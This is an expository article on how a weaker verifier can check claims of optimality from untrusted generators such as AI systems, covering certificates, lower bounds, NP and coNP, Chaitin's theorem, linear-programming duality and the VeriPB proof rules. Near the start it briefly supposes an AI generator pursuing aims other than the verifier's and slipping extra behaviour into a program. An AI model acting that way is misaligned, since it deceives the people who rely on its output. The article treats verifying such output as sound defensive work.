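# Certifying that proofs and programs from untrusted AI generators are optimal

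## The parts of a certified claim that an answer is optimal

An answer to a problem is optimal if it is valid and no other valid answer has a lower value of the quantity being minimized, such as the length of a route, the number of steps in a proof or the running time of a program. Finding an optimal answer usually takes a large search, and the party that runs the search is often not the party that needs the answer. An engineer sends a scheduling problem to a commercial solver, or a mathematician asks an AI system for the shortest proof of a lemma. In both cases a strong system, the untrusted generator, gives an answer to a weaker party, the verifier, and claims that it is optimal. The generator may have bugs, and if it is an AI system, it may also aim at something other than what the verifier asked for. The verifier cannot repeat the search but must still decide whether to accept the claim.

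A claim that an answer is optimal consists of two statements. The first is that a valid answer of some cost c exists. The answer itself proves this, so it serves as a witness that the least possible cost is at most c. The second is that no valid answer costs less than c, which is called a lower bound. Most of the difficulty lies in this second statement. If both hold, c is the least cost and the answer is optimal.

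Engineers save money with each instruction they remove from a program that runs billions of times a day, and they can stop trying once the program reaches a lower bound on its length. In mathematics, the exact minimum is often the result people want. For example, a sorting network puts a fixed number of values in order using a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares two values and swaps them if necessary. Mathematicians had long known of networks with 35 comparators for 11 values and 39 for 12. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved that no smaller ones exist.

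Another reason to require proof of optimality from an AI generator is that it limits the generator's control over the answer. If the request is only for a program that does a certain job, the generator can choose among countless programs, including some that also do something else. Requiring the shortest such program, with proof that it is the shortest, leaves far fewer choices, though several programs may tie for shortest.

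### A route through four towns

Six roads join four towns, A, B, C and D. The road lengths in kilometres are AB 3, BC 4, CD 5, DA 6, AC 7 and BD 8. A driver wants the shortest round trip through all four towns, and a generator proposes A–B–C–D–A, at 18 km. This route is the witness, and the verifier checks it by confirming that it visits every town once and adding up its four road lengths.

The lower bound must hold for every possible round trip. In this example the verifier could check them all, since four towns allow only three round trips (ignoring direction and starting point), and the other two are 23 and 25 km long. Ten towns allow 181,440. For a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, the number is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998* page.

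A proof can cover all round trips without listing any. Each round trip uses exactly two roads at each town, and together those two are at least as long as the two shortest roads there.

| Town | Two shortest roads | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 6 | 9 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| C | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| D | 5 and 6 | 11 |

The sums add up to 36 km. This total counts each road of the trip twice, once at each end, so no round trip is shorter than half of it, 18 km. The witness is a route of exactly 18 km, so it is optimal.

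Now suppose a new tunnel shortens the road AC from 7 km to 4 km. The proposed route is still the shortest, because the other two are now 20 and 22 km. But the sums in the table now total 33, so the lower bound drops to 16.5 km, which rounds up to 17 km because all lengths are whole numbers. The optimality gap is the difference between the value of the witness and the best proved lower bound, in this case 1 km. A gap of zero proves optimality. A positive gap alone does not show whether a better answer exists or the bound is merely weak.

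Large problems can stay in this condition for years. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, and the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page lists the records for an instance with 1,904,711 places around the world. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour by 44 metres, to 7,515,755,912 metres. The best lower bound, 7,512,218,268 metres, dates from June 2007. Nobody knows whether Nagata's tour is optimal, but it is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, and that guarantee is enough for most purposes.

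The witness and the lower bound can also take very different amounts of work. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table of walking times for the Korean bars on 10 December 2024 and had a first tour an hour later. The next day Helsgaun had a better one, of 15,386,177 seconds. That tour was optimal, but proving it took about two more months. The whole project used some 44 years of processor time.

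### Certificates and certifying algorithms

A certificate is data that comes with an answer and lets a checker, usually a small program, confirm a claim about the answer without repeating the search. The table of road lengths above is a certificate for the bound of 18 km. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gave the general idea its standard form. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, and a checker accepts (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is correct for x. The paper uses "witness" and "certificate" as synonyms, but for optimality it helps to distinguish them, because the witness is the answer itself and the lower bound needs its own certificate.

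The idea is ancient, but it became a design principle for software libraries because of a bug. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher maintained LEDA, a library of algorithms that included a test of whether a network of points and lines is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossings. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug. The program had always supported a "yes" with a drawing, but it gave no evidence for a "no", which is a claim about all possible drawings, just as a lower bound is a claim about all possible routes. Mehlhorn and Näher changed the program to accompany every "no" with one of two forbidden patterns found in the network, either of which rules out a planar drawing.

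Verifiers should also check the witness. McConnell and colleagues report that Mathematica 4.2, a widely used system for mathematical computation, returned 2 as the optimum when asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2.

A good certificate can be much easier to understand than the algorithm behind it. Suppose the problem is to find the shortest one-way drive from A to each other town on the original map. The certificate gives each town a number: 0 for A, 3 for B, 7 for C and 6 for D. The checker confirms that along each road, in either direction, the number rises by no more than the road's length. The number therefore never exceeds the distance driven from A, so every drive to C is at least 7 km long. The drive A–B–C is exactly 7 km, so no drive to C is shorter. A verifier can follow this argument without knowing how the generator found the numbers or why suitable numbers exist for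 every map.

Certificates are useful when nobody trusts the generator. McConnell and colleagues point out that if someone tampers with the program and the checker still accepts, the result is correct, so the tampering doesn't matter to the user. The guarantee covers one input at a time, so an accepted answer gives no assurance about answers to other inputs. A rejection does not show that the answer was wrong, because the fault may lie only in the certificate.

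Checking also tends to take less computing time than searching. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a certificate for a computation that had taken more than 136 years of processor time. Their checker needed about 569 hours, or 24 days. The certificate keeps the two parts of the claim separate. The tour is a list of cities in order, and the lower bound is a tree of cases that together cover every possible tour, with a bound for each case. Applegate and colleagues trace the practice back to 1954, when George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a problem with 49 American cities and printed the tour in one figure and the proof of its optimality in the next.

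### Five properties of an optimality certificate

In automated planning, a planner looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Checking that no lower-cost plan exists is hard, even though checking that a given plan works is routine. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, set out five requirements for a certificate of optimality. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, restated them as soundness, completeness, efficient generation, efficient verification and generality.

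Soundness means that if the checker accepts a certificate, the answer is optimal. Systems that rely on chance weaken this to allow a small, stated probability of error. Soundness is a mathematical property of the certificate format, so one proof covers every certificate in that format. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a development for the proof assistant Isabelle, contains a machine-checked soundness proof for the format of Dold and colleagues. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, helped produce the proof, and a human author steered them.

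Completeness, the converse of soundness, means that every optimal answer has a certificate that the checker accepts. The method of the two shortest roads is sound but not complete. After the tunnel opens, the 18 km route is optimal, but the method cannot show it.

A format has efficient generation if an existing algorithm can produce certificates with modest extra work, formally at most polynomial overhead. This can fail even where the lower bound is obvious. One of the two approaches that Mugdan and colleagues tried adds a budget just below the plan's cost to the original task and has a planner certify that the new task has no solution. They apply it to a room with n lights, each with its own switch, where any plan needs at least n steps because each switch has to move once. A good planner finds the n-step plan after examining n situations, but to certify that no shorter plan exists, the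 same planner has to examine 2ⁿ − 1 − n situations, which is over a billion for 30 lights. Memory can also be an obstacle. Logging each step of the sorting-network search as it ran would have taken a prohibitive amount of extra memory, so *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* reconstructed a certificate from the final state of the search.

Efficient verification requires that the checker's running time grow at most polynomially with the size of the task and of the certificate. A certificate may therefore be extremely long and still count as efficiently verifiable, because the checker's allowed time grows with the certificate's length.

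Finally, generality means that many different algorithms can produce the certificates. Mugdan and colleagues' other approach, a system of proof rules, suits planners that search forward from the start. Dold and colleagues object that it fits poorly with planners that rely on tables computed backward from the goal. Their own format handles at least one important family of such tables, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that it is general.

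Soundness is the most important of these properties when the generator is untrusted. An unsound format lets the generator pass off a false claim as proved, which is worse than having no certificate. A format that is incomplete or takes too much computation only leaves some true claims without certificates.

### What "shortest" and "fastest" refer to

Calling an answer optimal means nothing until someone has chosen what to measure. A tour of Korean bars, for example, was proved shortest according to a table of walking times that a routing program estimated from map data. The proof doesn't cover other tables, under which a different tour might be shortest.

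The shortest program for a task depends on the programming language. If a language gains a one-symbol command that sorts a list, its shortest sorting program becomes one symbol long, and a lower bound of forty symbols that was true before the change becomes false. Similarly, turning a difficult lemma into an axiom shortens every proof that relied on it. A claim that a program is the fastest must also specify the machine, the inputs, and whether it refers to the worst case or the average. The inputs matter because the fastest program on lists of ten items may be far too slow on a list of a million.

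The claim must define the valid answers just as carefully. If the driver in the example does not have to return home, the drive A–B–C–D is 12 km long and the bound of 18 km no longer holds. The verifier must fix the problem, the valid answers and the cost measure before the generator begins, because a generator that can choose the cost measure afterwards can make almost any answer optimal.

### NP and coNP

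Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has names for the two sides of an optimality claim. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm quickly. "Is there a round trip of at most 18 km?" is in NP because the trip itself is the certificate. The definition requires no evidence when the answer is "no".

coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is every round trip at least 18 km long?" belongs to coNP, since a single trip of 17 km would refute it. "Short" and "quickly" have a technical meaning here: the length of the certificate and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as a doubling with every added town, is too fast.

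To know that 18 km is optimal, a verifier needs proof that an 18 km trip exists and that no trip is shorter. The first claim is in NP, so it has a short certificate if it is true. The second is in coNP, which guarantees only a short refutation if it is false, and a true lower bound may have no short proof. For one-way drives, the numbered towns always provide a short proof of the lower bound. For round trips, nobody has found a kind of certificate that always stays short, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. Individual round trips can still have certificates of manageable size. Applegate and colleagues certified the tour of 85,900 cities with a file that takes up 8.1 megabytes when compressed.

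## Which claims of optimality can have short certificates

Whether every true claim of optimality has a short certificate depends on what the generator minimized. For routes, the answer depends on an open problem. For logical formulas, even checking the witness can be infeasible. For unrestricted computer programs, most true claims have no proof of any length.

### Claims about an exact minimum

Like the claim about the 18 km round trip, any claim that a length is the exact minimum for a route combines an NP claim with a coNP claim. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class DP for such combinations in 1982. A question is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when an NP question and a coNP question both have the answer "yes". Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that the exact travelling salesman question is among the hardest in DP, so it is at least as hard as every question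 in NP or coNP.

Suppose that every true claim of the form "the shortest round trip has length exactly k" had a short, quickly checkable certificate. These certificates could also be used to answer questions that seem unrelated to length, such as whether a train can visit each of n stations once and return to its start using only existing direct lines. A "yes" has a short certificate, the route itself. For a "no", let the distance between two stations be 1 if a direct line joins them and 2 otherwise. The train can make the journey exactly when the shortest round trip has length n. If it cannot, the shortest round trip has some greater length, such as n + 1, and the short certificate for that length would also prove the "no".

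The railway question is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a fast procedure translates any other NP question into a railway question with the same answer. The imagined format would therefore give short certificates for the "no" answers to every question in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, there is a short certificate for every true claim that no trip is shorter than k, and so for the optimality of every shortest round trip.

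Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast algorithm can answer every question in NP without a certificate. If such an algorithm existed, it would recognize a "no" as quickly as a "yes", and NP would equal coNP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Two months earlier, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

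*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) gives two familiar reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. The first is that every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The second is the experience of people who design algorithms. The paper warns that such evidence has limits. The exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other results, illustrates these limits. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm that runs in roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps.

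That algorithm is still far too slow to show that NP equals coNP, since its running time grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating round trips into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation is a reason to be somewhat less confident that NP ≠ coNP, but it isn't evidence that the two classes are equal.

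### Certificates for approximate bounds

A verifier could settle for a lower bound close to the minimum, but for some problems there is a sharp limit to how close a short certificate can always come. For example, suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. Suppose we pick corridors one by one, no two sharing a junction, until no more can be added. If we pick m corridors, the museum needs at least m guards, because no guard can cover two of them. Posting guards at both ends of each picked corridor takes 2m guards and is enough, since any corridor left unguarded could have been added to the list. Every museum therefore has a list of corridors that serves as a short certificate for a lower bound of at least half the minimum.

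No format can do noticeably better for every museum unless NP = coNP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that approximating this minimum within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every question in NP. If every museum had a short certificate for a bound of at least 51 per cent of the minimum, those certificates could prove the "no" answers to NP questions. Individual museums may still have much better certificates. In a museum with a single corridor, for instance, the list proves that one guard is the minimum.

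An optimality claim may lack a short certificate even when the optimal value is small. A CNOT gate acts on two quantum bits and flips the second if the first is 1. In a circuit of CNOT gates, gates that act on separate bits can operate at the same time, in one layer, and engineers want as few layers as possible. A square table of zeros and ones completely describes what the circuit does, so a checker can compute the table for a proposed circuit and compare it with the one requested. However, *On the Complexity of Minimal CNOT Circuit Synthesis* (2026) proved that deciding whether three layers are enough is NP-complete. If a generator presents a four-layer circuit, the verifier may therefore have no short way to confirm that three layers would be too few. Claims about shortest proofs face similar barriers.

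### Formulas and circuits

The verifier can check the witness quickly for routes and CNOT circuits, but may not be able to for logical formulas. A formula combines variables, each true or false, using AND, OR and NOT. Its length is the number of times variables occur in it. For example, given (x AND y) OR (x AND z), of length 4, a generator returns x AND (y OR z), of length 3, and claims that no equivalent formula is shorter.

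The verifier can check that the two formulas agree on all eight combinations of values. The lower bound has a short certificate. If y is true and z is false, changing x changes the result, so every equivalent formula must contain x. Similar pairs of inputs show that such a formula must also contain y and z, so its length is at least 3.

With 40 variables there are over a trillion combinations of values. The claim that two formulas agree on all of them is in coNP, so a proposed shorter formula no longer proves an upper bound by itself. The lower bound is harder to certify, because one must show that every shorter formula gives the wrong result on some input. A list with one such input for each shorter formula would be astronomically long.

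The minimum equivalent expression problem is to decide whether some formula of length at most k agrees with a given formula on every input. It has the form "is there an x such that for every y something holds?" Questions of this form make up a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP and coNP on its first level. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved in 2008 that the problem is as hard as any in this class. Complexity theorists expect the second level to be strictly harder than the first. But if NP = coNP, all levels of the hierarchy coincide, and even the claim that a formula is as short as possible would have a short certificate.

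The difficulty drops if the verifier has the complete table of the function's values instead of a formula for it. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given such a table and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the table. A circuit, unlike a formula, can use an intermediate result several times. For n variables the table has 2ⁿ rows, and a checker can test a proposed circuit on every row in time polynomial in the table's length, so the problem is in NP. Deciding whether a given circuit is the smallest is in coNP.

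Whether the problem is NP-complete has been open since the early 1970s, when Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of NP-completeness, reportedly delayed publishing his results in the hope of including this problem among them. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) still listed the question as unresolved in March 2026, and the theory section of OpenAI's October catalogue has no entry that settles it. If the problem is NP-complete, short certificates for all smallest circuits would imply NP = coNP, just as for round trips. A proof that it is not NP-complete would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, practically every problem in NP is NP-complete.

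There is evidence in both directions. Two close relatives of the problem are NP-hard under randomized translations. In one, the table has blank entries that the circuit may fill in freely, and in the other, the circuit has several outputs. As *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* recounts, Rahul Ilango showed in 2020 that the version with blank entries is hard if the exponential time hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis has since been refuted, so this older result is no longer strong evidence. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango (2023) translated logical satisfiability into the full problem for circuits that may also consult a random function. He considers this the strongest evidence so far that the problem is NP-complete.

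On the other hand, Allender and Hirahara showed in 2017 that if one-way functions exist, a very rough approximation of the minimum circuit size is neither quickly computable nor NP-complete. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. In *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, Mazor and Pass (2026) used stronger cryptographic assumptions to rule out the usual kind of NP-completeness proof for an approximate version. In that kind of proof, a solution of the starting problem can be converted quickly into a small circuit and back. Other kinds of proof remain possible. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) studied a variant in which the input is a compact sampling procedure instead of a table. They gave a conditional proof of NP-hardness that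 avoids the full two-way conversion, and showed that no proof with the two-way conversion exists under the same assumptions. If the original minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete, the proof will probably have to avoid the full two-way conversion too.

Lower bounds on circuit size are very hard to prove in practice. Almost every function of n variables needs roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 20 variables, that is over 50,000 gates. But for decades, the best lower bound for any explicitly described function in NP, in circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, was about 5n, which is 100 gates for 20 variables. In November 2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* proved the first bound that grows faster than linearly in n. It is of the order of n(log n)^η for some constant η > 0, still very far below 2ⁿ/n.

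In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found one reason for the difficulty. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe it in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, many arguments for lower bounds implicitly contain a fast test that reads the table of a function, accepts at least half of all functions and rejects every function with a small circuit. Cryptography relies on functions that have small circuits but look random to every fast procedure, so if cryptography is secure, no such test can exist for circuits in general. The most familiar arguments therefore will not produce short certificates. This doesn't rule out short certificates altogether, because a certificate can contain information that the verifier could not have worked out from the table alone.

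### Shortest programs

Programs in ordinary programming languages can contain loops, so they may never stop. The simplest task for such a program is to print a particular string of zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. Any program that prints s is a witness for an upper bound on K(s), and the verifier can check it by running it, given enough time. To confirm a lower bound, the verifier must show that every shorter program fails to print s. However long the verifier waits, some of them may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop.

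When running the programs does not show which is shortest, a proof might, but only for programs up to a certain length, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s. His theorem concerns a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. The system must be consistent, so that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and strong enough to confirm the result of any finite computation. The argument has five steps.

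1. Choose a number L. Write a search program that goes through all proofs of the system in order of length and looks for one that ends in the statement "K(s) > L" for some string s. When it finds the first such proof, it prints that string s and stops.
2. Estimate the length of the search program. The part that generates and checks proofs is the same for every L. Let its length be c bits. Only the number L itself varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ L bits. The whole program is therefore about c + log₂ L bits long.
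3. Choose L large enough that c + log₂ L is smaller than L. If c is 10,000, then L = 20,000 will do, because the number 20,000 takes 15 bits and the search program has about 10,015.
4. Suppose that the search finds a proof. The search program then prints s with about 10,015 bits, even though the system has just proved that every program for s needs more than 20,000.
5. The system can follow the run of the search program step by step, and so it can also prove that a program of about 10,015 bits prints s. It would then prove a contradiction. Since the system is consistent, the search never finds anything.

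So the system cannot prove "K(s) > L" for any string s. Yet the statement is true for all but finitely many strings, because fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have at most L bits and each prints at most one string.

A small change extends the argument to programs that take inputs. The search now looks for a proof that some program p, longer than L bits, is the shortest for its task. When it finds one, it runs p on its own input. The search program then gives the same results as p but is shorter, which again contradicts the proof. A consistent formal system can therefore prove a program shortest only if the program has at most L bits, and there are only finitely many of those. Yet infinitely many programs are the shortest for their tasks, because programs can do infinitely many different tasks and each task has a shortest program.

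Stronger axioms raise L but do not remove it. A generator could propose a new axiom that implies its program is optimal, but the verifier would need a justification for the axiom, which is no easier to find than one for the original claim.

Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits have a program shorter than 999,990 bits, because there are too few short programs. A verifier who produces a million-bit string by tossing a fair coin can therefore be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it has no program that short. If c is near 10,000, no proof can make this certain. When an untrusted generator supplies the string, the verifier loses even this confidence, because the generator may have computed the string with a short program.

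The proof of Chaitin's theorem ignores running time, and its search program could run for a very long time before printing anything. If the claim includes a time limit, a verifier can in principle run every shorter program up to that limit and check whether any prints the string. A true claim therefore always has a proof, and the obstacle is the length of the certificate. The question "Does some program of at most s bits print this string within t steps?" is in NP if certificates may have length polynomial in s, t and the length of the string. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira report that nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, though it has no fast algorithm if secure one-way functions exist.

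### Tasks without a fastest program

Every task that a program can do has a shortest program, even if nobody can prove which one it is. But Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program, even if one ignores constant factors.

Blum's speed-up theorem applies to any computable degree of improvement, for example from 2ᵗ steps to t steps. For this example, there is a yes-or-no task that a computer can solve, but for every program that solves it, another needs at most t steps wherever the first needs 2ᵗ, apart from finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes a million steps, the second takes at most 20, with those same exceptions. A third program improves on the second by the same degree, and so on without end.

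For such a task, the claim "this program is the fastest" is false of every program, so a sound checker will never accept it. A verifier may still prove lower bounds on the running time, but no program will match a lower bound that holds for all programs on all large inputs, however good the generator is.

Blum built these tasks for the theorem, and practical tasks need not behave like them. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ arithmetic steps by the method taught in school, and from 1969 onward researchers lowered the exponent in many stages. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4 and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version was successfully rebuilt with two separate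 checking programs. The proof rules out an endless series of improvements to the exponent, but it does not identify a fastest program, because the exponent leaves out constant factors and factors that grow more slowly than every power of n.

### Worst cases and single instances

If NP ≠ coNP, every certificate format leaves some shortest round trips without a short certificate. This limit applies to a checker that must handle an infinite family of instances, and it doesn't rule out a short certificate for any particular trip. It is hard to say what it would mean for one map to have no short certificate in any format, because someone who had established that map's minimum by a long computation could build the result into the checker, which would then need no certificate for that map. The checker would still be sound, but the verifier would have to trust the long computation.

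Whether a claim has a short certificate also depends on the proof format. A one-line counting argument proves that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) cites this as a standard example of a claim that takes exponentially long proofs in weak systems of propositional logic, which have no means of counting. A generator that fails to deliver a short certificate in one format may therefore succeed in another. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow connected the choice of format to the general barrier by showing that NP = coNP exactly if some proof system has short proofs for all logical formulas that are true under every assignment of values. Researchers have proved that many weak systems lack short proofs for some of these formulas, but they have not proved this for all systems.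 A verifier who can question the generator over several rounds can also check some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate.

Real problems are often easier than the worst case suggests. Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. He tells students to treat NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches. Real road maps and schedules have structure that the worst cases lack, and such structure helped make the certified tour of 85,900 cities possible. But good results on typical instances are less reassuring if an adversarial generator can choose the instance as well as the answer.

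Chaitin's theorem also leaves many particular cases open. With the figures used above, it does not rule out proofs of optimality for programs of up to 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters, and many useful routines are shorter than that. It does not guarantee that such proofs exist, and other obstacles may prevent them. Programs without loops always stop, so the halting problem does not arise for them.

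Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, draws a much broader conclusion about verification. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checks it. That checker may contain errors, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. Yampolskiy therefore argues that one can raise the probability that a proof is correct but never reach certainty, "even in theory". He applies this argument to mathematical proofs, software and artificial intelligence, and concludes that AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe.

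Yampolskiy's regress is real, but it is a different kind of limit from the ones in this section. It applies equally to the claim that a route is 18 km long and to the claim that no route is shorter, so it can't explain why the first is easy to certify and the second hard. The regress would remain even if every true claim had a one-line certificate, and Chaitin's limit doesn't depend on whether the checker is fallible. Yampolskiy also lists exponentially long proofs, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Rice's theorem among the obstacles to verification. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs compute, but it leaves open whether someone can prove a given program correct.

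Yampolskiy's conclusion about AI concerns how a whole system will behave in situations its designers did not foresee. A verifier who receives a route with a certificate doesn't need to predict that behaviour. A more capable generator can help this verifier, because it may find a short certificate that a weaker one would have missed, while the work of checking the certificate stays the same. Yampolskiy's proposal that more capable systems are harder to predict, control or verify may well be true of the generator itself. The only part of the regress that remains for a certified answer is the chance that the checker is wrong, and Yampolskiy accepts that repeated verification can make this chance as small as the available resources allow.

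## Optimality certificates for optimization problems

Some optimization problems have a short certificate for every optimal answer. The main examples are linear programs, which minimize a weighted sum of variables subject to requirements on other weighted sums, and allow the variables to take fractional values. Most practical problems also require whole numbers, because they involve decisions such as which roads to drive or how many guards to hire. For these problems, linear programming usually proves only part of the lower bound. Solvers prove the rest by rounding and by splitting the problem into cases. They can record both kinds of step in a proof log, from which a checker can re-derive the solver's conclusion.

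### Linear programs and their duals

Suppose a museum has five junctions in a ring, numbered 1 to 5, with a corridor between each pair of neighbours, including 5 and 1. As before, every corridor needs a guard at one end or both, and the museum wants as few guards as possible. Let xᵢ be the number of guards at junction i. The corridor between 1 and 2 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the other four corridors have requirements of the same form. The total number of guards is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. For now, a junction can have a fraction of a guard, such as half.

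We can prove a lower bound by multiplying each requirement by ½ and adding the results. Each junction lies on two corridors, so each variable appears twice with the coefficient ½, and the sum is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 2.5. The museum therefore needs at least 2.5 guards.

The same method works for every linear program. Suppose that the variables x₁, …, xₙ are at least zero and have costs c₁, …, cₙ, and that requirement number i is aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ bᵢ. Choose a multiplier yᵢ ≥ 0 for each requirement so that, for every variable xⱼ, the sum of yᵢaᵢⱼ over all requirements is at most cⱼ. Then

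Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≥ Σⱼ (Σᵢ yᵢaᵢⱼ) xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ yᵢbᵢ.

The first inequality holds because no xⱼ is negative. The second holds because no yᵢ is negative and every requirement is met. The last expression does not contain x, so it is a lower bound on the cost of every valid answer. Mathematicians call this weak duality. Finding the multipliers that give the highest bound is another linear program, the dual of the first.

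The multipliers are a certificate for the bound. A checker only has to confirm that none is negative and that each variable's coefficients add up to no more than its coefficient in the objective. Solvers usually calculate with rounded decimals, but small errors do little harm. Replacing ½ with 0.499 still proves a bound of 2.495 guards for the ring. If the multipliers were 0.501 instead, each variable's total would be 1.002, which is more than its objective coefficient of 1, so the checker would reject the certificate.

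This kind of certificate is also complete for linear programs. If an optimal solution exists, then by the strong duality theorem some choice of multipliers gives a lower bound equal to the optimal value. In the ring, half a guard at every junction meets all five requirements and uses 2.5 guards, so 2.5 is optimal if guards can be divided. The town numbers that certified the shortest one-way drives also solve a dual linear program, so suitable numbers exist for every map.

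### Three guards for five junctions

Picking corridors that share no junction proves only that the ring needs at least 2 guards, because at most two such corridors can be picked. No multipliers can prove a bound above 2.5, because the solution with half-guards meets every requirement with a total of 2.5 guards. A proof of a higher bound has to use the fact that real guards can't be split, so their number must be whole.

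1. Add the five corridor requirements. Each variable appears twice, so 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) ≥ 5.
2. Divide by 2 to get x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 2.5.
3. The left side is a whole number, so it is at least 3.

Guards at junctions 1, 3 and 4 cover all five corridors, so 3 is optimal.

The rounding step rules out the solution with half-guards without ruling out any whole-number solution. The lower bound it gives depends on when the generator rounds. A museum with 100 separate rings of this kind needs 300 guards. If the generator adds all 500 requirements and then divides by 2, it gets a lower bound of 250, which is already a whole number, so rounding doesn't improve it. If it rounds within each ring before adding, it gets 300. On larger problems, the hard part is finding which requirements to combine before each rounding.

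Splitting the problem into two cases gives the same bound. If junction 1 has no guard, junctions 2 and 5 need one each, and the corridor between 3 and 4 needs a third. If junction 1 has a guard, corridors 2–3 and 4–5 need two more. Either way, the total is at least 3. Branch-and-bound solvers make such splits repeatedly and drop a case as soon as its lower bound rules out an improvement on the best answer so far.

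A short certificate is no longer guaranteed when the variables must be whole numbers. If every variable is 0 or 1, adding inequalities and rounding can prove any true lower bound, but the proof may be very long. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997 that some true statements require exponentially long proofs of this kind.

### The rules of VeriPB

Many developers of solvers log such arguments in VeriPB, a proof format with a checker of the same name. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*, set out its rules. Every variable is 0 or 1, the negation of x is 1 − x, and every statement is a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients. Four basic rules produce inequalities that follow from earlier ones:

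- Literal axioms: the solver may use x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 for any variable x.
- Linear combination: it may multiply inequalities by positive whole numbers and add them.
- Division: it may divide an inequality by a positive whole number and round up all the coefficients and the right-hand side. The checker first rewrites the inequality so that no coefficient is negative, so rounding up a coefficient can only increase the left side.
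- Saturation: it may reduce any coefficient that is larger than the right-hand side. In 5x + y ≥ 3, for example, x = 1 is already enough, so 3x + y ≥ 3 has the same solutions.

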